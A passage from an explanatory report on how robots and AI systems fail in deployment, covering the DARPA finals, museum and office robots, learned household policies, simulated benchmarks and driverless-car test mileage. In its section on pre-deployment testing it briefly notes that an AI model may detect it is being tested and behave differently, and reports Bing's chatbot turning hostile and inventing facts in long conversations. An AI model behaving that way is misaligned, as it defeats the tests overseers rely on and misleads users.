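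Atkeson and colleagues also recommend training operators under realistic conditions and making interfaces much simpler, with no typing, few options and a way to undo errors. Their ideal is a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. The operators in the finals had practised for months and still made errors, so training alone is unlikely to be enough.

A robot also needs something safe to do when its operators can't reach it. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the link should have been good, and the robot stood there. CHIMP lost contact while it was driving and crashed the car. Both teams could have programmed their robots to continue or stop on their own.

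The final ranking did not reward teams for avoiding human rescue. WPI-CMU ranked below teams whose robots had fallen and is missing from the top six in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Leaves Brilliant PR Legacy*. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a disaster robot is useless if people have to rescue it. Of the teams that attempted all the tasks, they think WPI-CMU and CHIMP, which got up after its fall, would have survived both runs at a real disaster site, but KAIST and the others would not.

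### Lindsey and its visitors

Robots in public buildings are usually surrounded by untrained people. Lindsey is a robot that has guided tours at an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England, since 2018. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide) analyses 11,325 failures that Lindsey logged between January 2019 and October 2022. When the robot could not move on, it usually displayed or spoke a request for help.

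| Failure | Request to visitors | Number | Someone helped | Robot recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Give the robot a slight push | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| No route past obstacles | Drag the robot clear | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Emergency button pressed | Release the button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| Robot lost its position | Fetch staff to return it to its charger | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| Robot in a closed-off area | Fetch staff to push it out | 44 | 34% | 0% |
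| Visitors stopped the interaction | None | 5,194 | – | – |
| Visitors walked away | None | 470 | – | – |

In half of the failures (5,664), visitors left or ended the interaction early, and the robot had no way to win them back. These may not be failures at all, because visitors may have stopped after seeing enough. They may also have stopped because the robot was slow, dull or hard to understand, and the log doesn't record the reason. The reason matters to a museum, because a robot that drives perfectly but bores visitors isn't much use as a guide.

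The other 5,661 failures were technical, about 13 per day of operation. People helped with 80 percent of them, and 72 percent ended in a recovery. Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that visitors answered some requests more often because those requests were easier to understand and took less effort. This explanation fits the bumper, which needed only a slight push, and the two failures that required a visitor to find a member of staff.

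The explanation doesn't fit the emergency button well. Releasing a button is easier than dragging a robot away from an obstacle, yet people did it less often. Perhaps whoever pressed the button wanted the robot to stay where it was, or other visitors were afraid to touch an emergency control. The log doesn't show which, if either, is true. The bumper figure may also be too high, because the robot counted any push after a collision as help, even from someone who hadn't understood its request.

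The two rates in the table measure success differently. Releasing the emergency button counts as a success in itself, but dragging the robot clear counts only if the robot then reaches its destination. About a third of the people who tried to drag it clear did not succeed. When the robot had lost its position or entered a closed-off area, people helped 54 times, but it recovered only seven times. Willing bystanders are therefore much better at rescuing a blocked robot than one that is wrong about where it is.

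### Which failures people hold against a robot

People who watch a robot also have to judge when to rely on it. In the 2026 experiment by Violette and colleagues, 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a rubbish bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so moving from a confident bet on the robot (+4) to a hesitant bet on the coin (−1) would be a change of −5.

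| What the robot did in the first video | Type of failure | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | Slip | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | Mistake | +0.19 |

Slips and freezes reduced people's confidence more than mistakes did, but the evidence for a difference between failure types is weak. Only about 30 people watched each video, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The order does not follow the harm done, since a robot that freezes damages nothing, while one that throws away a flask destroys someone's property. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% said the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still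 on the table.

Confidence also returned quickly. After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95 percent of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. If people at work react the same way, they will probably notice a robot that drops things or stops, but may overlook one that smoothly does the wrong job. The participants had no robot in front of them and could not intervene, so they may behave differently at work.

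### Two measures of autonomy

The STRANDS robots had to work for weeks in an office and a care home with no engineer beside them. Hawes and colleagues used two measures to judge how well they managed. Total system lifetime is how long the robot remains available to work autonomously before an unrecoverable failure or unrequested expert help ends the run. The other measure is

autonomy percentage = time spent on tasks ÷ time the robot was allowed to work autonomously

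Hawes and colleagues added autonomy percentage as a second measure because a robot could reach a long lifetime by doing nothing. If it stood on its charger for a month, its lifetime would be a month and its autonomy percentage zero. But autonomy percentage can also mislead. If a robot crashes after every hour of work and an engineer restarts it within two minutes, it has a lifetime of one hour but an autonomy percentage of 97 percent.

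Slow work also raises the autonomy percentage. In 2015 the care-home robot spent 53.5 percent of its permitted time on tasks and the office robot 51.1 percent, but the office robot completed about 132 tasks a day and the care-home robot about 32. The tasks were different, since checking a fire door is quick and offering information to residents can take tens of minutes. But a robot that took twice as long over every task could also have raised its percentage. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure covers the quality of the work.

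The office robot's 28-day run looks good on both measures. It ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. The robot was not working on a task for almost half of its permitted time, mostly because it was charging or had failed. In the office in 2014, the share of time not spent on tasks was more than 80 percent.

The run also depended on people in the building, whose help did not count against the lifetime. When a STRANDS robot could not find a route, it first waited and tried again, then reversed along the path it had taken, and finally requested help. After a bump, it immediately requested a push. Del Duchetto and colleagues report that around a third of the robots' failures needed human help after every automatic recovery had failed.

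The recovery log for the two 2015 deployments, which lasted about 62 days in total, lists 177 recoveries from a pressed bumper. Each one required a person to push the robot, so people had to do this almost three times a day. The log also lists 707 recoveries after a robot found no route, and an unknown share of those involved people too. This is a small burden in an office, but the first pressed bumper would probably have ended the run if the building had been empty.

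### CoBot and TritonBot

The CoBots, four robots that ran errands at Carnegie Mellon University, were designed to depend on people. They had no arms, so they asked for help with anything that required hands. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach "symbiotic autonomy". The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's CoBot Robots Reach 1,000-Kilometer Milestone of Autonomous Operation* (Spice, 2014), describes the robots as working "without human supervision". Both descriptions are accurate, because the many people who helped the robots were not supervising them.

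*The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that operators did not have to correct the robot's estimate of its position in more than 93 percent of 3,199 runs. This is a good result for localisation, but it excludes the help that the robots requested with their errands. More than 80 percent of the corrections came within the first 500 metres of a run, which Biswas and Veloso attribute largely to operators entering the wrong starting position.

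The distances alone do not establish that explanation, because the average run was only about 310 metres long. If run lengths followed an exponential distribution, about 80 percent of all driving took place within the first 500 metres of a run, so corrections would have clustered there even if they were equally likely at every metre. Biswas and Veloso also found that operators often had trouble re-entering the position correctly, and some runs needed a second correction soon after the first.

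TritonBot, the receptionist robot at the University of California San Diego, had much closer supervision at first. According to *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots*, a student with a wireless stop button watched it throughout its first 108.7-hour deployment in February 2018. Each hour of the robot's work therefore took an hour of a person's time. *Robotic Reliability Engineering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that supervision this close "defeats the purpose of autonomy".

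In summer 2019 the team left the robot unattended, but only after switching it to a mode in which it stood still and asked trivia questions. It ran for 1,902 hours with a mean time between failures of 952 hours. Visitors interacted with it for 1.1 of those hours, partly because access to the room was restricted. The mean time between failures is therefore evidence that the computer and software could keep running, but weak evidence of how the robot would cope with people. When the onboard computer failed on 17 July, nobody reset it until 8 August.

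That autumn, TritonBot went back to giving tours, and its operator kept a dated log of every problem and intervention. The log has 46 entries for 44 working days. In ten of them, the operator knew or suspected that people had touched the robot or its controls. They turned its head, pressed the emergency stop, muted the microphone and turned down the speaker. The robot lost a whole day of work while the microphone was muted, because it kept greeting visitors but could not hear their answers. Another person, perhaps trying to help, stopped the robot and pushed it back to its charging dock but did not connect it properly, and the battery ran flat.

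A software bug was a bigger problem than visitors. In 14 entries, the program that controlled the robot's behaviour had lost contact with a logging service and someone had to restart it. The team deliberately left this bug unfixed to study a recurring failure.

The dissertation gives a mean time between failures of 57 hours for this period. The robot ran for only 195 hours, so that would mean three or four failures, far fewer than are in the log. The figure makes sense if it includes nights and weekends. About 1,780 hours passed between the first and last entries, which at that rate gives 31 failures, or one for every 6.3 hours of running time.

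### What a claim of autonomy leaves out

People often call a robot autonomous when no expert had to step in, but this can leave out most of the help it received. Visitors to the Lincoln museum resolved 4,099 of Lindsey's 5,661 technical failures. If the museum counted only the 1,562 that visitors did not resolve, the robot's mean time between failures would be 3.6 times as long, without any change to the robot.

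The longer figure is the right one for planning the museum's staffing, as long as visitors keep coming. It would be badly wrong for the same robot in a warehouse at night, where every pressed bumper would stop it until morning. Bystanders are part of a robot's operating conditions, as weather is for a driverless car, but descriptions of those conditions rarely mention them.

When a paper leaves out the helpers, readers also can't tell what the robot costs to run. The literature describes both TritonBot and the STRANDS robot as autonomous service robots, but TritonBot needed a student's full attention, while the STRANDS robot needed an occasional push from people who were passing anyway, probably a few minutes of help a day. A company running a hundred robots could afford that occasional help but not a minder for each robot.

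Some human help is hard to count, even for a careful team. An operator who only watches a robot may still have prevented a failure by choosing an easy route or a quiet hour. When an operator steps in, nobody can be sure that the robot would have failed otherwise. The WPI-CMU operators saw the robot's foot across two cinder blocks and stopped it before it fell, so the finals recorded no fall. The team's two clean runs depended on the operators as much as on the robot.

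## Robots that run on learned policies

Learned policies can replace much of the code that engineers wrote by hand for the museum guides and the DARPA robots. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that one neural network for balance and movement replaced 109,504 hand-written lines in the company's humanoid. Companies also train policies on more and more examples, hoping that robots will cope with places and objects nobody prepared them for.

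Getting learned policies to work in new settings has been difficult. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such policies, describes doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting as a bigger challenge than feats of agility. According to *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a model trained with over 10,000 hours of demonstrations, most robot systems still work well only in the settings and on the hardware used in their training.

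### From images and an instruction to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. The 96 phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* ran on one called π0. Its output is a probability distribution, written as

π(A | o, g)

Here o is what the robot observes, g is the instruction, and A is a "chunk", or short sequence of joint movements.

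The network first divides each camera image into a grid and converts each part into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists with the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. To produce a chunk, π0 starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form movements like those in its training data for a similar scene. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and begins again. If a chunk contained 30 movements and the robot made 30 a second, it would work from the same images for up to a second.

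Networks that interpret language are usually too slow to control a robot's joints directly. Figure AI's *Helix* describes a two-part model. The slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and the faster part turns the result into movements 200 times a second, so the robot can adjust its grip while the slower part is still working.

Most training is by imitation. Software adjusts the network until its movements match those in recorded demonstrations. The network learns what people did in similar scenes, but the basic method does not require it to check whether a movement worked.

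### How these failures differ from those of hand-written code

A hand-written controller often fails because one of its assumptions is false, such as RHINO's assumption that only the robot's location changes. Engineers can find the assumption in the code and add a filter or a check. The museum robot Chips used a battery voltage test written by its engineers to detect that it had missed its charging socket.

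A learned policy has no such line, and its small errors can compound, as Agia described. For example, a hand that closes a centimetre too far to the left may hold a mug by its rim. The mug then tilts when the robot lifts it, and few demonstrations show how to put down a tilted mug.

The robot may also lose its grip on an object without detecting it. If the object slips while the hand hides it from the camera, the images can look almost the same as those from a successful attempt, so the robot moves its empty hand to the shelf and opens it. Better sensors help. The Decoder reports that Figure AI's newer robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as light as three grams. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, describes robots that pause and ask for clarification when they are uncertain, but this does not help if the robot has not detected the problem.

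A policy can therefore carry on after the task has failed. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes how such models may repeat a learned movement in a situation their training did not cover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* allowed for this when extracting the moments before a failure. It left out the last third of a second of each recording because that part might show what the robot did after the task had failed.

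Learned policies sometimes recover from errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure AI video in which a robot missed an object and tried again from a different angle. 极客公园 also describes robots that stepped back and changed their stance when they were badly placed for a task. Recordings of people probably contain many second tries, which a policy can imitate. But a video of a recovery does not show how often the robot recovers.

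Engineers correct a learned policy by changing what it trains on. After each failed attempt, the software for the 96 robots took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended. It searched recordings of successful attempts for similar stretches, typically kept the best ten, and used those more often in training. It never trained on the movements from the failed attempt. With this method, failures in phone packing fell from 25 in 120 attempts to 2. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 percent on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. These rates are high for real robots that handle soft materials and tools, but the robots had practised each task many times.

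### Ten steps at 96 percent

Even a high success rate for each step can produce a low one for a long task. If a task has ten steps, each of which works 96 percent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten work is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

The robot therefore finishes about two-thirds of its tasks. With twenty such steps it would finish 44 percent.

Retries can change this a great deal if the robot notices its errors. Suppose it may try each failed step once more. If p is the chance that a step works the first time, q is the chance that the robot notices a failure and r is the chance that the second try works, then

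chance that a step succeeds = p + (1 − p) × q × r

The table applies this to ten steps with p at 96 percent.

| Failures the robot notices | Chance that a second try works | Ten-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% |
| Half | 50% | 74% |
| Half | 96% | 81% |
| All | 50% | 82% |
| All | 96% | 98% |

A robot that detects every failure and can repeat the failed step becomes almost fully reliable without getting any better at the step itself. If it detects only half of its failures, extra retries hardly help. Even with unlimited retries, it would complete only 81 percent of tasks, because it doesn't repeat a step when it misses the failure.

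The second column is often the weaker part in practice. A robot can pick up a towel it has dropped, but an egg will have broken. A second try may also fail for the same reason as the first, such as an object too slippery for the hand.

The steps in a task are rarely equally reliable. A task with nine steps at 99.5 percent and one at 70 percent succeeds about 67 percent of the time, about as often as a task with ten steps at 96 percent. Engineers who see only the final score can't distinguish the two, although they could fix most of the problem in the first task by improving a single step.

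### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure AI tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in homes its robots had never entered. Adcock (2026), the chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots put away toys, folded towels and made beds.

"Without any new training" means that the model had no training in these homes or with these objects. 박정환 (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of the company's write-up, that the company had already trained the model on each chore elsewhere. Training began with Index, a data set of people's behaviour that Figure AI collects through an app, according to its *Introducing Index*. The engineers then used data from other places to make three versions of the model, one for each chore,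 and kept each version fixed across all 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots. Staff used an AI model and then their own review to check that none of these items appeared in the training data for the chores.

Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels differently before each attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, so one toy left on the floor meant failure. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety. The time limits were one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

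To measure the effect of the Index data, Figure AI trained a second model without it and kept everything else the same.

| Chore | Without Index data | With Index data |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

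Figure AI reports 9 percent for the model without Index data, but its counts give 8.3 percent, a difference that doesn't affect the result. The Index data increased the number of completed chores almost sevenfold. Because everything else was the same, this is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in homes it has not seen.

On a long chore, the success rate for the whole task improves more than the success rate for each object. If a robot must put away 14 toys and each is an independent step, a 40 percent success rate for the whole room implies about 94 percent for each toy, and the 5 percent rate without Index data implies about 81 percent. The failure rate per toy therefore fell by about two-thirds, while the number of fully tidied rooms rose eightfold. If the failure rate per toy fell by another two-thirds, to about 2 percent, the robot would tidy roughly three rooms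 in four.

Figure AI ran the test itself. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Blind scoring makes it harder to favour one model over another, but the company chose the homes and the chores. The writer at 极客公园 thought the homes in the video looked much like 30 well-lit show flats. Mistakes with toys, towels and bedding also do little harm, since most of these objects don't break when dropped.

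### Does 56 percent count as generalisation?

According to 极客公园, two people who work on competing robots criticised the results within days. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that 237 successes mean the robots failed almost half the time, and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove imitation learning does not generalise, because a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

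Zhao's point is sound for anyone buying a robot, because an owner who must check every room after the robot finishes saves little effort. Ensslen's definition is too strict because it treats every failure as a failure to generalise, although a robot may also fail at a chore in a home it knows well.

Figure AI compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it worked. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, working in the 30 new homes, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much training data for the chores. If the older model did no better in a place it had trained on, much of the remaining 44 percent probably comes from ordinary unreliability rather than from the unfamiliar homes. The two models differ in other ways, so a more direct test would run Helix 2.5 in a home that had supplied some of its training data.

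Figure AI expects more data to raise the success rate. It trained the model on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell every time. The results for the three smaller amounts predicted the result for the largest very closely. However, the average error can keep falling without the robot finishing more chores, because the model can improve at easy movements, such as walking to the bed, while it still misses the corner of the duvet. The success rates cover only one model trained with Index data and one trained without it, which is too few to show how quickly more data would help.

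### Car parts, clothes and phones

Other learned policies have scored much higher. In November, Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. It described the work as a proof of concept. Sunday Robotics reports that its model ACT-2 folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 percent) without help, but 极客公园 warns that this can't be compared directly with Figure AI's result.

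| Test | Setting | What the score describes | Success | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar homes | Whole household chores | 56% | Figure AI |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Car production lines | Picking and packing parts | 96% | Google DeepMind |
| ACT-2 | Clothes folding | Single garments | 99.1% | Sunday Robotics |
| Fleet-trained π0 | Phone-packing stations | Whole packing task | 98.3% | The policy's developers |

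Task length could explain much of the gap between Helix 2.5 and Gemini Robotics 2.5. If 96 percent is the success rate for a single part, a robot would pack 14 parts without an error 56 percent of the time. This equals Helix 2.5's overall score, although Helix 2.5 did worse with the toys, which are the closest match to packing parts. The remaining difference may come from the setting. Engineers decide how parts arrive on a production line, while staff scattered the toys over sofas, tables and floors.

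Task length explains less of the gap between Helix 2.5 and ACT-2. At ACT-2's success rate of 99.1 percent per garment, a robot would fold four in a row 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Helix 2.5's four towels. But Helix 2.5 also had to put every towel in a basket and work on whatever surface each home had.

Phone packing has several stages and the score covers all of them, so the result shows that a learned policy can be dependable over a sequence of steps when the stations and objects stay much the same. A controlled setting makes reliability easier to achieve, as it did for the museum robots that kept to fixed routes.

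Every result in the table comes from the policy's own developers, and no two tests used the same tasks. The results also don't show how the robots would perform for a customer who chose the objects and the room.

### Where attempts break down

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one scoring system for 1,156 tasks across 47 kinds of robot. The tasks are grouped into 35 suites, 26 adapted from earlier benchmarks and nine built by the researchers. All the tasks are simulated, and the only physical trial was a small demonstration in which two AI models played a buzz-wire game with a robot arm.

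The exam tests general AI models that can write and run programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, not vision-language-action models like Helix. The tested models may send movement commands directly, write a controller or train a policy. The results are therefore evidence about where long physical tasks go wrong, but they don't predict how often a trained household robot would fail.

Eight models attempted a core set of 456 hard tasks, usually under more than one set of conditions. In the standard condition, a model receives only the robot's sensor data and usually can't start again after an error. The simulation pauses while the model computes its next move. In the privileged condition, the model can read the exact position of every object and restart any number of times. On the 391 tasks tested under both conditions, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight, solved 77 percent in the privileged condition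 and 30 percent in the standard one.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra each advantage separately in a new set of runs.

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and exact object positions | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact positions and unlimited restarts | 68% |

Restarts helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene. In about two-thirds of the successes with restarts, the model went back to a saved point and repeated only the difficult steps. A real robot can't return to a saved point. It can try again to pick up a part, but if the part has rolled under a machine, the robot can't reset it to its earlier position.

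The researchers divided 427 of the tasks into stages to find where the failures began. For example, putting a tomato in a closed fridge requires the fridge to be open, then the tomato to be inside, then the fridge to be closed. AI models labelled the stage where each failed attempt went wrong, based on either an event that could not be undone, such as a fall, or the earliest mistake that the robot's controller did not correct. The labels could be biased, because most came from a model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra.

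Different models tended to fail at the same stage. When two of the three strongest models failed the same standard test, they failed at the same stage 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent expected by chance. Across all eight models, failures were usually most common at the first stage. A single weak step therefore explains many of these results better than ten equally risky steps. In one test, seven of the eight models caught a thrown ball in a cup but failed to catch it a second time.

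Losing privileged access raised failure rates most in stages that required precision. The rate for assembling parts rose from 34 to 80 percent, while the rate for placing objects rose from 23 to 35 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had to fit the front guard of a fan to within 5 degrees of its axis, but it held the guard more than 36 degrees off and kept pushing, which moved the whole fan. Knowing exact positions barely helped with precise stages. GPT-6 Astra solved 21 percent of its earlier failures in these stages when given exact positions, 19 percent in a rerun without that information, and 36 percent with restarts.

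Time pressure made the tasks harder still. Of 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for the model to respond and 17 when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4.

Learned control did have a clear advantage in one task, a soccer match between humanoid robots. When the models could use a graphics processor and training software, most trained a policy. Four of 20 attempts won without privileged access, and all four used a trained policy. In the version without these tools, the models wrote the robots' gaits by hand and won none of 20 attempts. Wang and colleagues note that the versions differ in several ways, so training may not explain the whole difference. But the result is consistent with Figure AI's decision to replace its hand-written movement code.

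Each model made only one attempt per test. The core set leaves out tasks that a weaker model had already solved, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. A simulated robot also has no worn gears or loose cables. Where the models failed is more informative than their scores, because models from different companies failed in the same places.

### The missing hours between interventions

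None of these success rates measures how long a robot can work before it needs a person. For Figure AI's test, the time limits give a rough upper bound on the average working time per failed chore. If all 420 attempts had used their full permitted time, they would have taken about 72 hours, and 183 of them failed. That averages to at most 24 minutes of work per failure, and probably less, because many attempts must have ended early.

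This is not an MTBF in the sense Carlson used for rescue robots. A Helix 2.5 robot that left a toy under the sofa had failed its chore but could start the next one without a repair. Some owners would pick up the toy and hardly notice, while others would consider it a reason to return the robot.

The possible measures differ widely for the phone-packing fleet. If incidents that began within two minutes of each other count as one, the fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one every 35 robot-hours. People also had to label outcomes and reset workspaces so that the robots could keep learning. If they did this after each of the 9,834 attempts, each robot needed someone about every four minutes. An ordinary production line would not need the labels, and new phones would arrive automatically, so its figure must lie between the two.

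The success rates for Helix 2.5 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 don't include a count of hours between interventions in ordinary use. A useful count would include help from both remote operators and people in the room, as well as the time staff spent preparing the space. It would also give the reason for each intervention, so that a customer could see whether the robot stopped and asked for help or someone caught it putting the wrong thing in the bin.

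## Why tests before deployment miss failures

Most of the failures described so far surprised engineers who had already tested their machines. The DARPA teams had rehearsed on replicas of the course, and Waymo's cars had driven for years before a power cut left many of them waiting at dark traffic lights. A test can miss a failure because it is too short, has easier conditions than deployment, or measures the wrong thing. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

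### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers can use this to work out how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record implausible. By convention, they call a record implausible if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, which gives

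highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that completes ten attempts without failing could still have a failure rate of one in four. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is more than about 30, so showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts.

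The same problem affects tests that count hours. The RoboX platform averaged one critical failure every 15.3 hours. At a constant rate, ten one-hour demonstrations would have a 52 percent chance of all running without a critical failure. But a robot working ten or eleven hours a day in an exhibition would fail on about half its days, and ten such robots would have six or seven failures a day in total. The failure rate is the same in both settings, but ten hours of testing is too short to distinguish a robot that fails every 15 hours from one that fails every 1,500.

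### 275 million miles without a death

For rare and serious harm, the numbers become impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. The cars have to drive until that chance falls to 5 percent:

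n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

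Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing it is below a limit. The random variation in a count of k deaths is about √k, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list discussion among safety engineers, accepted this calculation but asked why anyone would assume only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released its product. Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could show before release, and concluded that driving alone could not provide enough evidence about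 deaths and injuries.

Waymo still considers its 271 million driverless miles too few for a separate result on deaths. It also changed the software many times over those miles, so they were not all driven by the same version.

### Ways around the mileage problem

A test can be shorter if it counts events more common than deaths. The next table applies Kalra and Paddock's formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison. These rates count crashes in a few cities, while the death rate counts people killed nationwide, so the test distances are only roughly comparable.

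| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash that deploys an airbag | 1.6 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million |

A company could drive 0.8 million miles with a small test fleet. Over that distance, Waymo's cars would have about a 40 percent chance of being in at least one injury crash, even though their rate of such crashes is less than a fifth of the human rate. Because other drivers also cause crashes, the company would do better to compare crash rates than to demand a clean record.

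Counting a common outcome is a good substitute for counting a rare one only if the two have similar causes. A car that brakes well in traffic will have fewer injuries and fewer deaths. But a car that passes stopped school buses will have hardly any more minor crashes, and it could still kill a child. Near misses and hard braking are even more common than minor crashes, so counting them gives results sooner, but they are less closely connected with deaths.

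A company can simulate as many miles as its computing budget allows, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. These miles count as evidence only if the simulator includes the situations that cause crashes, in realistic proportions, and if the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones. Cruise's staff, for example, probably would not have thought to include a pedestrian trapped under the car.

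The remaining option is to release the system in stages and keep measuring. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* goes further and presents early, widespread use as a way to make the cars safer, since they would travel more miles and learn faster. This argument is strong if the cars are already at least as safe as the drivers they replace, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows how hard that is to know beforehand. If the cars are less safe, other road users face more danger while the cars learn.

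### Easier conditions than real use

More test attempts help only if they resemble the work the robot will do. In many robot tests, someone puts the objects and the robot back in place after each attempt. This makes the attempts comparable, but it also prevents failures caused by what the robot did earlier. For example, a household robot that leaves a drawer open may walk into it during its next task. Frequent restarts also hide defects whose effects build up slowly, such as memory leaks.

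Tests of software agents usually begin each task with fresh files and no earlier conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example of what such tests can miss. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it became hostile or invented facts during long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Tests with only short exchanges would have missed most of this behaviour.

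The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. CORE-Bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. Its designers took the tasks from a website where the code was known to work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting on a corrected version of the benchmark, and the model solved 97.4 percent of the 39 tasks.

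They then tested the same model and setting on 20 papers whose code might or might not run, with five of the researchers working alongside it. In 19 of 25 sessions (76 percent), the agent did all the work apart from the initial set-up. In the other six, it received help ranging from a minor suggestion to a complete change of direction. With so few sessions, the true share could be anywhere from about 57 to 89 percent, and the help may not have been essential. The study also had no independent answers to check the agent's results against. Even so, the comparison suggests how much a benchmark score can depend on removing the broken cases beforehand.

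The agent was still very useful. Researchers working alone took 2.1 times as long, and five of their 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit, while no session with the agent did. The benchmark indicated fairly well that the agent could do this kind of work, but it poorly predicted how often someone would have to help.

Expert handlers also affect test results. An engineer who knows a robot's weak points may unconsciously put a cup where the gripper can reach it. For software agents, much of this expertise is in the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and returns the results of its actions. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in OpenAI's scaffold and 51.3 percent in the scaffold built for the benchmark. A company that puts the model into its own software may get a result closer to the first figure or the second.

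Videos are weaker evidence than any of these tests, because viewers rarely know how many attempts the company filmed. A robot that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the company shows only a successful attempt, the video looks the same as one of a robot that never fails.

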